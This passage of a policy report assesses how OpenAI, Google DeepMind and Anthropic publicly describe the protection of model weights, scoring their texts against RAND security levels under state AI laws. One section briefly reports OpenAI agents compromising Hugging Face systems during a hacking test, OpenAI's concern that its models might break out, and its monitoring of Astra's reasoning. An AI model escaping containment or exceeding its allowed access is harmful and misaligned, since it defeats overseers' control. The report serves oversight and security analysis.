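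OpenAI, by contrast, decided in August 2026 that its model Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems unaided, and it tightened its protection of the weights as a result. Google says its own security may often exceed the minimum it recommends. Even so, a reader who relies on Google's text alone should assume that a determined state could steal a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

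Google expects AI research to speed up because models work together with a company's tools and procedures, not because of a model alone. Someone who stole only the weights would then gain less, which in Google's view is a reason against very expensive security at the first AI research threshold. A thief would have to rebuild the surrounding tools, but a state that can steal weights can probably steal code as well, and Dean thought research secrets would be easier to steal than weights. If the tools matter that much, Google's argument is at least as good a reason to guard them more closely as it is to guard the weights less.

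Google does not apply this reasoning at the next threshold. For a model that can automate a whole research team, it accepts that exceptional security is worth "substantial innovation costs". But it says the whole industry must adopt level 4, so it has not promised to reach that level on its own. It believes its recommendations will be of limited use to society if other companies don't follow them, which is partly true because a thief who can steal an equivalent model from a less secure rival has little need for Google's.

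### The measures, and the figures nobody gives

OpenAI is the most concrete about what it does now. It sorts its measures under four headings:

- **Unreleased weights:** encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, and access controls and inspections at the buildings that house the servers.
- **Interfaces to the weights:** access for authorised staff only, with regular reviews of who has it, limits on the rate of use, and monitoring.
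- **Insiders:** screening and regular training of staff, monitoring for unusual activity, and isolated environments for running models, with outgoing connections restricted by default.
- **Assurance:** internal and external testing, including simulated attacks, and audits against two common standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

The mention of physical security is welcome, since the law may not require it. OpenAI mentions restricting outgoing connections only in relation to running models, so it is unclear whether the restriction also covers the systems that store the weights. Some of the wording is loose, such as the statement that OpenAI "may" monitor and log the granting of access to interfaces. OpenAI also promises incident response "27/7/365", evidently a typo for 24/7/365.

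Google DeepMind gives examples of measures it might take, whereas OpenAI describes current practice. The extra measures at level 2+ "may include" dedicated teams for insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, checks for tampering with training data, and proactive searches for intruders. They may also include exercises that imitate attacks by well-resourced adversaries, including "advanced persistent threat" groups. Security specialists mostly use that term for hackers who work for states, so Google may test its defences against stronger attackers than level 2+ is designed for. At level 4, the examples are isolating the weights, improving data centre security and reducing the points of attack. Google says it already applies state-of-the-art security through its general infrastructure, but it doesn't commit to any item on these lists.

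According to its website, Anthropic guards its models against insiders with two-party controls, so that one person can't get access alone, and it checks each user's permission individually. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the company also restricted outgoing network traffic in May 2025 to help detect and prevent the theft of weights.

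Neither Google nor OpenAI gives figures that would help a reader judge how hard the weights are to steal, such as how many people can read the weights, how much data can leave in a month, how many copies exist or how many people work on security. RAND's benchmarks use figures of this kind to distinguish one security level from the next. The phrase "approval by more than one person" could mean approval by any two colleagues, or by several people including a senior executive, as RAND requires for full copies at SL3.

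Redaction doesn't explain the lack of figures, because neither company marks any text as removed.

### When the protection begins

OpenAI's security measures already apply to frontier models in general. The company sorts models into three tiers of danger for each of hacking, weapons and loss of control, but it doesn't connect the tiers to security. Under the framework, a model that can design a new pathogen gets the same protection as one that gives a chemistry student little help. One advantage is that readers can tell which measures cover a model without knowing what it can do.

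Each security level that Google's framework recommends applies once a model crosses the corresponding threshold, so the reader needs to know which thresholds Google's models have crossed. The framework doesn't record that, or which level protects the models today. The reader has to look for the crossed thresholds in Google's reports on individual models.

Even a model that crosses a threshold may not get the recommended level. Google DeepMind allows itself to continue developing or deploying the model if any of these is true:

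1. Its security has reached the recommended level.
2. Google judges the existing security adequate in some other way, for example because it matches or exceeds what protects similar models.
3. Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The second condition could cancel the first. If every developer's security were poor, Google could match the others and carry on. If every developer took this approach, none would have to improve. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar exception for safeguards, but with more conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival's unsafe release only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival and say publicly that it is relaxing its safeguards, whereas Google doesn't commit to telling anyone when it uses its exception.

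Google has also added a lower set of thresholds, which it calls tracked capability levels, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. These have no recommended security level, and Google only has to consider the security adequate.

#### Models that only employees use

Google's security conditions apply to "further development" as well as to release, so they cover models that Google never releases. Google is less strict about misuse, requiring safeguards such as refusals and account monitoring only when outsiders get access. For an internal model that could help build a weapon, weight security may be the main protection the framework calls for.

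Google commits to fully assessing a new model's dangerous abilities before first releasing it to outsiders. But a company could use a model internally for months before then, when Google might not yet know that the model needed better protection. Google tries to prevent this with "alert thresholds", which should warn it that a model is approaching a danger level, and says that it assesses models throughout development as appropriate. For AI research, it can also look at how fast its own work is going, which doesn't depend on a release date. This helps because research models are the likeliest targets for a rival state.

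OpenAI's processes for assessing risk mostly cover models released to outsiders. They cover internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework's security section has no such limit and refers to "unreleased model weights", so the measures it lists presumably protect internal models, even though OpenAI doesn't promise to assess what would happen if somebody stole one.

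### What changed after SB 53

OpenAI's security text became shorter. It had published a longer list in April 2025, as an appendix to the Preparedness Framework, five months before California enacted the law:

| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with "High" capability | Frontier models in general |
| Attackers | "External and internal adversaries" | Insiders |
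| Encryption | Mentioned in general terms | In storage and in transit |
| Access to sensitive systems | Only what the job requires; extra approvals possible | Approval by more than one person; rate limits on interfaces |
| Staff screening | Not mentioned | Employees and contractors |
| Suppliers | Continuous vetting of suppliers and software libraries | Not mentioned |
| Changes to critical systems | Review by more than one person | Not mentioned |
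| Audit findings | Periodic public summaries | Names the audits and certifications |

The older text covers more topics. The most serious omissions from the new one are suppliers and the promise to publish summaries of security findings and key metrics. The new text is more specific about the weights, and its measures don't depend on how dangerous a model is.

OpenAI has not withdrawn the older list, and it says the two documents together set out its practices. It has treated some models as High in hacking ability since February 2026, so the older requirements should apply to those. But the fuller description is now outside the SB 53 framework, in a document with less legal force. Someone who reads only the framework would miss half of what OpenAI has said about its security, and the law may not hold OpenAI to that half.

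Google DeepMind (2025) first recommended security levels for its thresholds in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025. Version 3.0 followed that September, the month California enacted SB 53, and recommended level 4 for models that automate AI research, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported. Both versions came out before the law took effect, so its taking effect did not prompt the link to RAND.

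Version 3.1, the first since then, raised the level for all three kinds of misuse to 2+ and added insiders and well-funded non-state groups to the attackers it considers. It also added a section on who is responsible for decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis of the update, considered it an improvement overall but called the new section thin and noted that the framework still relied on Google's own judgement. The section is a single paragraph and doesn't name a person or committee that could stop a model from proceeding.

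It is hard to attribute any of this to SB 53. Google's list of changes doesn't mention the law. OpenAI and Google both use the phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which has no counterpart in the California clause. OpenAI wrote its document for the European code as well, and the shared wording suggests that the code influenced both texts. SB 53 has most clearly affected how the companies arrange their documents. Anthropic and OpenAI now have one document for commitments they can be punished for breaking and another for what they consider good practice.

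The split has a drawback, but it may have prevented something worse. If the law had attached penalties to the voluntary policies, company lawyers would have had good reason to remove anything ambitious from them. Because the policies are separate, Anthropic and OpenAI can still publish aims they might fail to meet. Anthropic argues that the law also stops companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as models become more capable or competition intensifies. This is true of the subjects the law lists, but not of details, such as a list of attackers, that a company has put only in its voluntary policy.

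### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

The most informative account of weight security in 2026 came from OpenAI's announcements in August and September about one model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The company said it was introducing "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

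Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The company had tightened the isolation of programs that run model-written code, removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, and reduced standing privileges. It designed its networks so that someone who broke into one workload would not automatically gain access to the internet or other internal networks.

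OpenAI was mainly concerned that its own models might break out. Its agents had recently compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Many of the same measures would also hinder a human thief. A person or model that takes over one research program can't send the weights out if it finds no route to the internet.

The measures designed only for models are less useful against theft. OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying. It estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A dishonest administrator who copies the weights file without running the model wouldn't trigger this system. OpenAI evidently saw no great danger in publishing these figures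 about a security measure it currently uses, but it has not published comparable figures about access to the weights.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had increased the security of Astra's checkpoints through encryption and stronger access controls. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, so someone who steals a late one gets a nearly finished model.

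This is hard to reconcile with the framework of three months earlier, in which OpenAI had already said that it encrypted unreleased weights in storage and in transit. The new encryption may be stronger, for example by continuing while the model runs, or the earlier description may have been true of finished models but not of every checkpoint. OpenAI hasn't explained which. If the second explanation is correct, the framework overstated the protection of the files a thief would find most valuable, although no sentence in it was plainly false.

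OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, describes two routes to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model acting against its instructions. It doesn't list theft as a separate route. A thief with a stolen copy would count as a malicious user, but the safeguards OpenAI describes for malicious use are mainly refusals, filters and account monitoring, which don't stop someone who has the weights. Weight security is the only safeguard left against such a user, and the announcement doesn't assess how well it would work.

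OpenAI was also late in revising its rules. In the 2025 Preparedness Framework, it said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical ability. In mid-August, when one of its models might already have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as a future step. It had put stricter controls in place by then, so the delay affected the published description more than the security itself. A reader would have learned about these controls from a blog post well before finding them in a framework. The legal framework may not need to change at all, because OpenAI calls its list of measures "non-exhaustive" and can add to the list without contradicting the framework.

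### What Anthropic publishes voluntarily

Anthropic was voluntarily explaining its security before SB 53 took effect. Seven months earlier, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described how the company had implemented the ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4. Its best model until then, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the standard, but Anthropic introduced it early because it thought models due soon might cross the threshold. This approach is safer than waiting for a completed assessment, which would leave the weights less protected in the meantime.

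Anthropic now also publishes risk reports every three to six months. It says they cover the threats it has considered, the measures in place and its decision on whether to continue developing and deploying its models. Its board and the trust that helps choose the board receive the reports, and independent outsiders review them. A framework describes what a company generally does and can stay the same for a year. Risk reports are the better place to look for changes in weight security between editions of the framework, because each report applies to the models that exist when the company writes it.

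Anthropic also makes audit and compliance documents available through its trust portal, and says it hires independent assessors to evaluate its security. Suppliers that store or process its data must maintain a documented security programme and undergo independent audits. This partly covers supply-chain security, which OpenAI left out of its newer text, but the rule applies to suppliers that handle Anthropic's data, and a thief might also get in through a chip or software maker.

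## Matching a published description to a security level

Security sections mix measures already in place with plans, certificates and general assurances, so a reader has to separate these before assigning a level. The procedure below does this and produces a *floor*, the highest of RAND's levels that the text supports, and a *ceiling*, the highest level that the text doesn't rule out. A wider gap between them means the developer has left out more.

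### The procedure

1. Split the text into single claims. "We encrypt weights in storage and in transit" contains two.
2. Sort each claim as an attacker named, a control named, a certificate cited or an aim stated.
3. Compare the controls and certificates with RAND's benchmark measures.
4. Set the floor.
5. Set the ceiling.

A developer that claims to stop organised criminals has committed itself to a result, so the attacker it names can set the floor even if it describes no controls. Whether the claim is true is a separate matter. But the name may fit more than one of RAND's classes. Anthropic's 2025 security standard promised protection against "corporate espionage teams", and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that this includes the teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a team could have far more people and money than the ten professionals and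 $1 million in RAND's third class. When a name is ambiguous, the floor should be based on the weaker attacker.

Certificates are harder to match to a security level because SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the two that developers cite most readily, don't appear in the summary of RAND's benchmarks. RAND does refer to some stricter standards. SL3 calls for the measures in NIST's SP 800-171, a set of rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information. SL4 calls for compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. A developer that met one of these standards would still need the other measures at that level.

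"Zero trust" is a common phrase for a network that checks every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a forum post that compares companies' plans, lists "zero trust principles" among one company's safeguards. RAND uses a US government model with four stages of zero trust, and asks for the lowest stage at SL1 and the highest at SL4. A company that doesn't name its stage could be at any level from SL1 to SL4.

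If a developer says it is working towards a protection, it doesn't have that protection yet. The statement can therefore lower the highest security level that fits the developer's published description, but it never raises the lowest.

Deciding which level a published description supports takes some judgement. RAND's levels are cumulative and contain dozens of measures, so if a description had to include every measure, hardly any would support any level. A more useful rule is to pick eight characteristic measures for each level from SL2 to SL4, then give the description one point for each full match and half a point for each partial one. The description supports a level if it scores at least five points for that level and also passes every lower level. For SL1, the description only needs to mention encryption, restricted access, logging and multi-factor login. The numbers eight and five are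 arbitrary, but keeping them fixed lets a reader compare two developers, or two editions of one framework.

The ceiling starts at SL4, because no developer can reach SL5 yet. It falls if the developer admits to something that a level forbids. For example, RAND allows the whole relevant development team to access the weights at SL2 but not at SL3, so a developer that describes such access rules out SL3. The ceiling also falls if the developer excludes a class of attacker from its security goals or aims to stop only weaker attackers. The developer's actual security may be better than the ceiling, but readers have no grounds in its description to expect that.

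### A typical paragraph, measure by measure

This invented paragraph uses the kind of wording that developers publish:

> We protect unreleased model weights from internal and external parties. We encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and only authorised staff with multi-factor login can access them. More than one person must approve any export of weights. We log and monitor access, and we limit outbound traffic. Independent experts test our defences every year, and we hold ISO 27001 certification. We are working towards protection against the most sophisticated adversaries.

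The published description contains twelve claims. The first refers to attackers only by the law's phrase for everyone, so it doesn't identify a class of attacker. Nine of the others describe controls, one cites a certificate, and the last states an aim.

| Level | RAND's measure | In the paragraph | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Weights only on servers | Nothing | 0 |
| SL2 | Encryption in storage and transit, with managed keys | Encryption, but nothing about keys | ½ |
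| SL2 | Login with hardware security keys | Multi-factor login of an unknown kind | ½ |
| SL2 | Log of all sensitive actions | Access logs | 1 |
| SL2 | Guarded data centres | Nothing | 0 |
| SL2 | Outside testers | Yearly outside tests | 1 |
| SL2 | Review of suppliers' security | Nothing | 0 |
| SL2 | Security staff on call at all hours | Nothing | 0 |
| SL3 | Interface that makes copying hard | Nothing | 0 |
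| SL3 | Approval by several people | Required for exports | 1 |
| SL3 | Cap on the number of people with access | "Authorised staff", with no number | 0 |
| SL3 | Insider threat programme | Nothing | 0 |
| SL3 | Automated and human monitoring | Monitoring of an unknown kind | ½ |
| SL3 | Servers not shared with other companies | Nothing | 0 |
| SL3 | Continual tests by an elite team, some posing as insiders | Yearly tests by experts | ½ |
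| SL3 | Two independent layers of defence | Nothing | 0 |
| SL4 | Physically separate setup for the weights | Nothing | 0 |
| SL4 | Hardware limit on outgoing data | A limit, with no figure or mechanism | ½ |
| SL4 | Encryption while the model runs | Nothing | 0 |
| SL4 | Specialised hardware at every outside connection | Nothing | 0 |
| SL4 | Waiting period for code changes | Nothing | 0 |
| SL4 | No phones or laptops near the setup | Nothing | 0 |
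| SL4 | Testers with experience of intelligence agencies | Nothing | 0 |
| SL4 | Four independent layers of defence | Nothing | 0 |

The paragraph scores 3 at SL2, 2 at SL3 and ½ at SL4. Its floor is SL1 because it mentions all four SL1 basics, and its ceiling is SL4 because nothing in it conflicts with that level. In the closing aim, "the most sophisticated adversaries" more naturally describes RAND's fifth class, the top-priority operations of the most capable states, than intelligence agencies in general. If it meant intelligence agencies in general, the ceiling would drop to SL3.

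So a developer could publish this paragraph whether its weights were safe only from amateurs or from most operations by intelligence agencies. A reader who noticed only the paragraph's one SL3 measure, approval by several people, might credit the developer with SL3, even though the developer hasn't ruled out keeping copies of the weights on laptops.

### How much a limit on outgoing traffic is worth

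"We limit outbound traffic" earns half a point because it doesn't give the size of the limit, which determines how much protection it provides. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and a thief has 60 days to copy them, about as long as Dean's version of the levels allows. The thief needs to send about 0.39 megabytes (3 megabits) a second, which is less than one high-definition film stream uses.

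A limit well below 3 megabits a second would therefore stop the thief from finishing in time. A developer that capped the connection at 1 gigabit a second would also be limiting its outbound traffic, but the thief could copy out the whole file within hours.

The rate a thief needs depends on the size of the file and the time available. These rates are in megabits a second:

| Size of the file | 1 day | 1 week | 60 days | 1 year |
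|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 terabytes | 19 | 2.6 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 2 terabytes | 185 | 26 | 3.1 | 0.51 |
| 10 terabytes | 926 | 132 | 15 | 2.5 |

The top row could be the 2-terabyte model after a thief has compressed it to a tenth of its size. The thief could send that copy out within a year at about the speed of a dial-up modem, which would be very hard to notice in a large company's network traffic.

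For a 2-terabyte model, RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5% a year is about 0.025 megabits a second. Copying the full file in 60 days takes more than a hundred times that rate. A developer could therefore slow a thief enough that stealing the full file takes two months and still be far from meeting RAND's suggested limit.

Even a published figure is of little use unless the developer says what it applies to. For example, a limit on the office network doesn't protect a server that has its own connection, and a limit on each account does little against a thief who controls many accounts.

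### Results for the developers' texts

The levels in this table come from applying the procedure to the developers' wording. They are unofficial, the developers haven't endorsed them, and another careful reader could choose one level higher or lower.

| Text | Basis for the floor | Floor | Basis for the ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Controls: 5 points at SL2, 3½ at SL3, ½ at SL4 | SL2 | Nothing conflicts with SL4 | SL4 |
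| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Recommended levels and measures that it "may" use | None | Nothing conflicts with SL4 | SL4 |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 Security Standard, May 2025 | Attackers named, including organised cybercrime groups | SL2 | Excludes insiders who work with the weights | SL2 |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | No controls described | None | Aims only at non-state attackers | SL3 |

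OpenAI just meets the pass mark for SL2. It gets full points for logging, outside testing, physical security at its data centers and 24-hour incident response, and half points for encryption and login. It gets no points for supplier security or for keeping the weights off staff devices. If the pass mark were six, its floor would drop to SL1. The older list in its Preparedness Framework includes supplier vetting, which would raise the SL2 score to 6 but add nothing at SL3. At SL3, OpenAI scores well on insider threats and on requiring approval by several people. It would need 1.5 more points to pass, which it could get by disclosing a cap on the number of people with access and naming the kind of monitoring it uses.

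A reader of OpenAI's framework can therefore conclude that, if it is accurate, the weights are probably safe from a lone professional hacker. The framework doesn't give enough detail to judge whether they are safe from a criminal gang or a dishonest researcher, and it gives almost no information about protection against intelligence agencies.

Google's result is low, even though it is the only company here that uses RAND's levels, because it only recommends those levels, with exceptions, and its framework doesn't record which ones apply to its current models. If a report on a particular model gives the recommended level, and Google confirms that it has put that level in place, a reader can raise the floor for that model.

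Anthropic's text leaves no gap because Anthropic names both the attackers it covers and the ones it doesn't. It promises somewhat more than SL2, since it covers organised criminals from outside the company, but less than RAND's SL3, which also includes insiders with legitimate access. Anthropic's ceiling is low because it disclosed these limits. OpenAI's is two levels higher partly because OpenAI hasn't said which attackers it leaves out, so ceilings are not a sound basis for ranking developers.

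The attacker list dates from 2025 but may still matter. According to the Future of Life Institute, the April 2026 version of Anthropic's voluntary policy commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections where a model could help someone produce known kinds of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The wording of Anthropic's separate SB 53 framework could justify a different security level.

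xAI's floor depends on a single phrase. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a rating by the organisation SaferAI, quote the company as having "implemented appropriate information security standards", with no detail on what they are. Almost any company could write that.

### Common mistakes in reading a framework

The easiest mistake is to read a plan as a description of current practice. "We will", "we may" and "we aim to" often appear in the same paragraph as "we do", so the difference is easy to miss. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, writes that it "should" secure a sufficiently capable model so well that even a state-sponsored organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If G42 said it already did this, it would be claiming at least SL4. The statement is an aim for certain models, so it doesn't raise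 the minimum level that the description supports. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly referred to independent security audits that Stelling and colleagues describe as planned but not yet mandatory.

Readers also apply a rule for one model to all of them. Anthropic's 2025 policy described its ASL-2 measures in detail under six headings, including supply chain, offices and workforce, but described the higher ASL-3 standard mostly by the results it should achieve. Someone looking for controls could easily attribute the ASL-2 list to the newest model, which needed ASL-3. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise details security measures for models of High capability but not for those in the higher Critical tier. Labeling each claim with its model or tier when splitting the text helps prevent this mistake.

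An audit under SOC 2 or ISO 27001 covers only the scope that the company defines, which the certificate or report specifies. A company could have its customer service platform and office systems audited, leave out the cluster where it trains new models, and still accurately say in its framework that it is certified. A certification shouldn't count toward a security level unless its scope names the systems that hold the weights.

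A developer's silence about a security measure shouldn't be treated as an admission that the measure is missing. OpenAI's newer framework omits suppliers, but its older document covers them, so the omission doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped checking them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings have the same limit, since a company with strong security and sparse documentation could score below one with weaker security and clearer documentation. Omissions therefore don't change the ceiling. They can't raise the floor either, however good the company's reputation, because a developer would then gain by writing less.

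### How independent raters scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring by subject, and two others reviewed all the scores. They published the ratings in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026.

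One group of criteria, "containment measures", covers the controls that prevent theft of a model, so it is the closest thing to an independent score for weight security text. The Future of Life Institute's grades are broader. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One area is safety frameworks, but it has no separate grade for weight security.

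| Company | SaferAI: containment measures | SaferAI: whole framework | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 18% | Not included |
| Microsoft | 49% | 18% | Not included |
| Anthropic | 40% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 40% | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 10% | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 0% | 16% | D |

Amazon is far ahead on security in SaferAI's scoring, although its framework as a whole is only average. The framework describes Amazon's security infrastructure in nearly three pages, including its encryption method and the certification level of the service that manages its keys. Such details would earn a full point for encryption at SL2, where OpenAI gets half. But they don't show that Amazon's weights are safer than OpenAI's from a foreign intelligence service. SaferAI scores how precisely and completely a company describes its security, so a company could score well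 by describing an SL2 system in detail.

Stelling and colleagues gave a separate score for whether companies set a standard that their security must meet. G42 scored highest, at 90%, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Google DeepMind and Meta got 75%, and OpenAI got 10% because it didn't specify how much security would be enough. OpenAI's low score is consistent with the wide gap between its floor and ceiling. The procedure rates Google and G42 less favorably than SaferAI does because it counts only protection that a company says it has now, while SaferAI also credits a clear standard for future security. SaferAI's score is therefore more useful for judging how a company will treat future models.

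Readers can learn very little from counting which companies mention weight security. In December 2025, METR found that 11 of 12 published policies mentioned it, the exception being the policy of the South Korean company Naver. xAI was among the 11, yet Stelling and colleagues gave its measures 0%, the same as Naver's.

Both ratings mostly assess documents other than those developers published under the state laws, which limits their use for judging disclosures under those laws. SaferAI rated Anthropic on the May 2025 version of its voluntary policy, which it considered more comprehensive than Anthropic's SB 53 framework. The Future of Life Institute assessed both the voluntary policy and the March 2026 version of the SB 53 framework. Both raters judged OpenAI on its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, so neither score reflects the security section OpenAI published for SB 53.

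### What experts think the real levels are

Ratings of text can't determine where a company lies between its floor and its ceiling. People who work with the companies' security teams may know better, but they rarely publish their estimates. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force on SL5, estimated in a May 2025 talk that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that some of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower.

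Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate and that companies don't state their levels publicly. Thiergart named no company as an example of any level and gave no method that others could repeat. Still, the task force had about 40 members from across the industry, so Thiergart was better placed to judge than someone who had only read the frameworks. Dean had made a similar outside estimate a few months earlier, placing start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and Google perhaps at level 3.

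Both estimates fit the readings above. OpenAI's text supports SL2 and does not rule out SL3, which is about where Thiergart placed most of the industry. The agreement is weak evidence, because a range of SL2 to SL4 would fit almost any estimate. Thiergart also mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Google is widely regarded as a leader in security, and SL3 is meant to prevent this kind of insider theft, although documents are much easier to steal than weights.

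Both estimates date from May 2025 or earlier and could now be too low or too high. Companies have since added protections, including those OpenAI announced for Astra, but AI models have also made attackers more capable. Without a newer estimate, SL2 is a sensible working assumption for a large developer whose published description supports that level. A developer that wants readers to assume SL3 should have to publish the details that would justify it.

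## Checking whether the published description is true

The levels assigned so far assume that developers describe their security accurately. Readers can't check for themselves how many people have access to the weights, so how much a framework can be trusted depends on who can verify it and what consequences the developer would face for a false description.

### The duty to comply and the ban on false statements

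In all three states, a large frontier developer must comply with its own framework. Suppose the framework requires two people to approve every export of weights, but the company routinely lets one engineer approve exports alone. The company has broken the law, even if nobody stole anything and its executives thought staff were following the rule.

A separate rule bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages that risk, and about whether it follows its framework. "Materially" excludes trivial errors, such as giving the wrong name for a firewall. The ban on misleading statements also covers some that are literally true. For example, a developer that wrote "we encrypt our weights" while an unencrypted copy sat on a research server would mislead its readers, even if its other copies were encrypted.

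This ban also covers statements outside the framework. Because catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a model, a claim about weight security in a blog post or a voluntary policy is probably a statement about managing that risk. So a developer can't falsely claim to be following a voluntary policy, even though the duty to comply doesn't cover such policies.

The ban has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so honesty alone isn't enough. For example, a security chief may sincerely believe that there are no weights on laptops, but it's hard to call that statement reasonable if nobody has checked. The exception doesn't cover the duty to comply with the framework, so a developer can't use it as a defence for failing to do so.

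| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Ban on false statements begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
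| Act protects employees who report violations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

Illinois has two dates because its act takes effect in 2027 but postpones some duties by a year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The ban on false statements isn't postponed.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large frontier developer, and it would hardly pay for a year of the two dozen security staff that RAND expects at SL3. Late amendments to SB 53 cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The laws don't explain how to count violations, so an attorney general might argue that repeating one false claim in several documents counts as several violations.

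A customer or rival who discovers a false claim can't sue under any of these laws, and has to persuade the attorney general to act or rely on another law. The attorneys general are also limited, because none of the three acts gives them a right to inspect a developer's systems. New York may eventually get more information than the other states, because its act lets the office that administers it consider further reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

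### Employees who know the description is false

A developer's own security staff are the most likely to notice a false description. California and Illinois forbid developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation to the attorney general, and from using contracts to stop them from reporting. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, so an engineer could report one if she knows that hundreds of people can copy the weights but the framework gives the number as twenty.

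California's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The whistleblower part of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, defines those incidents more broadly than the state's reporting rules do. It includes a theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property, even if nobody is hurt. This makes it easier for employees who guard model weights to show that they are protected. If such an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

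The same late amendments that cut the penalty also removed contractors' protection. This matters for weight security because companies often hire outsiders to test their defences or guard their buildings. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports, so readers won't learn which developer's framework an employee disputed.

### Why a stated level is easier to test

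If a developer writes that it protects its weights with "appropriate" security, California's attorney general could prove the statement false only by establishing what security was appropriate, which experts dispute, and showing that the developer fell short of it by enough to matter. Even then, the developer could reply that it had a reasonable view of a difficult question.

A claim to meet SL3 is much easier for the state to check, because an investigator can look for each measure in RAND's benchmark. The developer could still answer that it used other, equally effective measures, but it would have to say what they were.

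Testers can also attack the system. In the version of the levels that Dean wrote for *AI 2027*, a developer at a given level has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker. Suppose that hired testers as capable as that attacker make three independent attempts and reach the weights twice. If the developer's true chance of stopping each attempt were 95%, a result that bad would occur less than 1% of the time. To confirm with 95% confidence that the developer stops at least 95% of attempts, the testers would have to fail 59 times in a row, and no company will commission that many attacks. Outside testing can therefore expose an inflated level much more easily than it can confirm a true one. It can't check a claim of "appropriate" security at all, because nobody has said which result would count against that claim.

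### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that will have an outsider check whether the published description is true. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030. An analysis for the California State Assembly explained that the delay would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The enacted law dropped the audits.

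Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, beginning on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The act doesn't say when the first audit must be finished, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028 or later. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then, though they wouldn't have to publish it.

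The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor will therefore be the first outsider with a right under these laws to read the redacted text and judge whether redacting it was necessary. The developer may require the auditor to read the documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible because an auditor's laptop containing details about weight security would be a target for theft.

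The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and redactions
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for the framework and enough power to carry it out
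- the auditor's methods, the kind of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest

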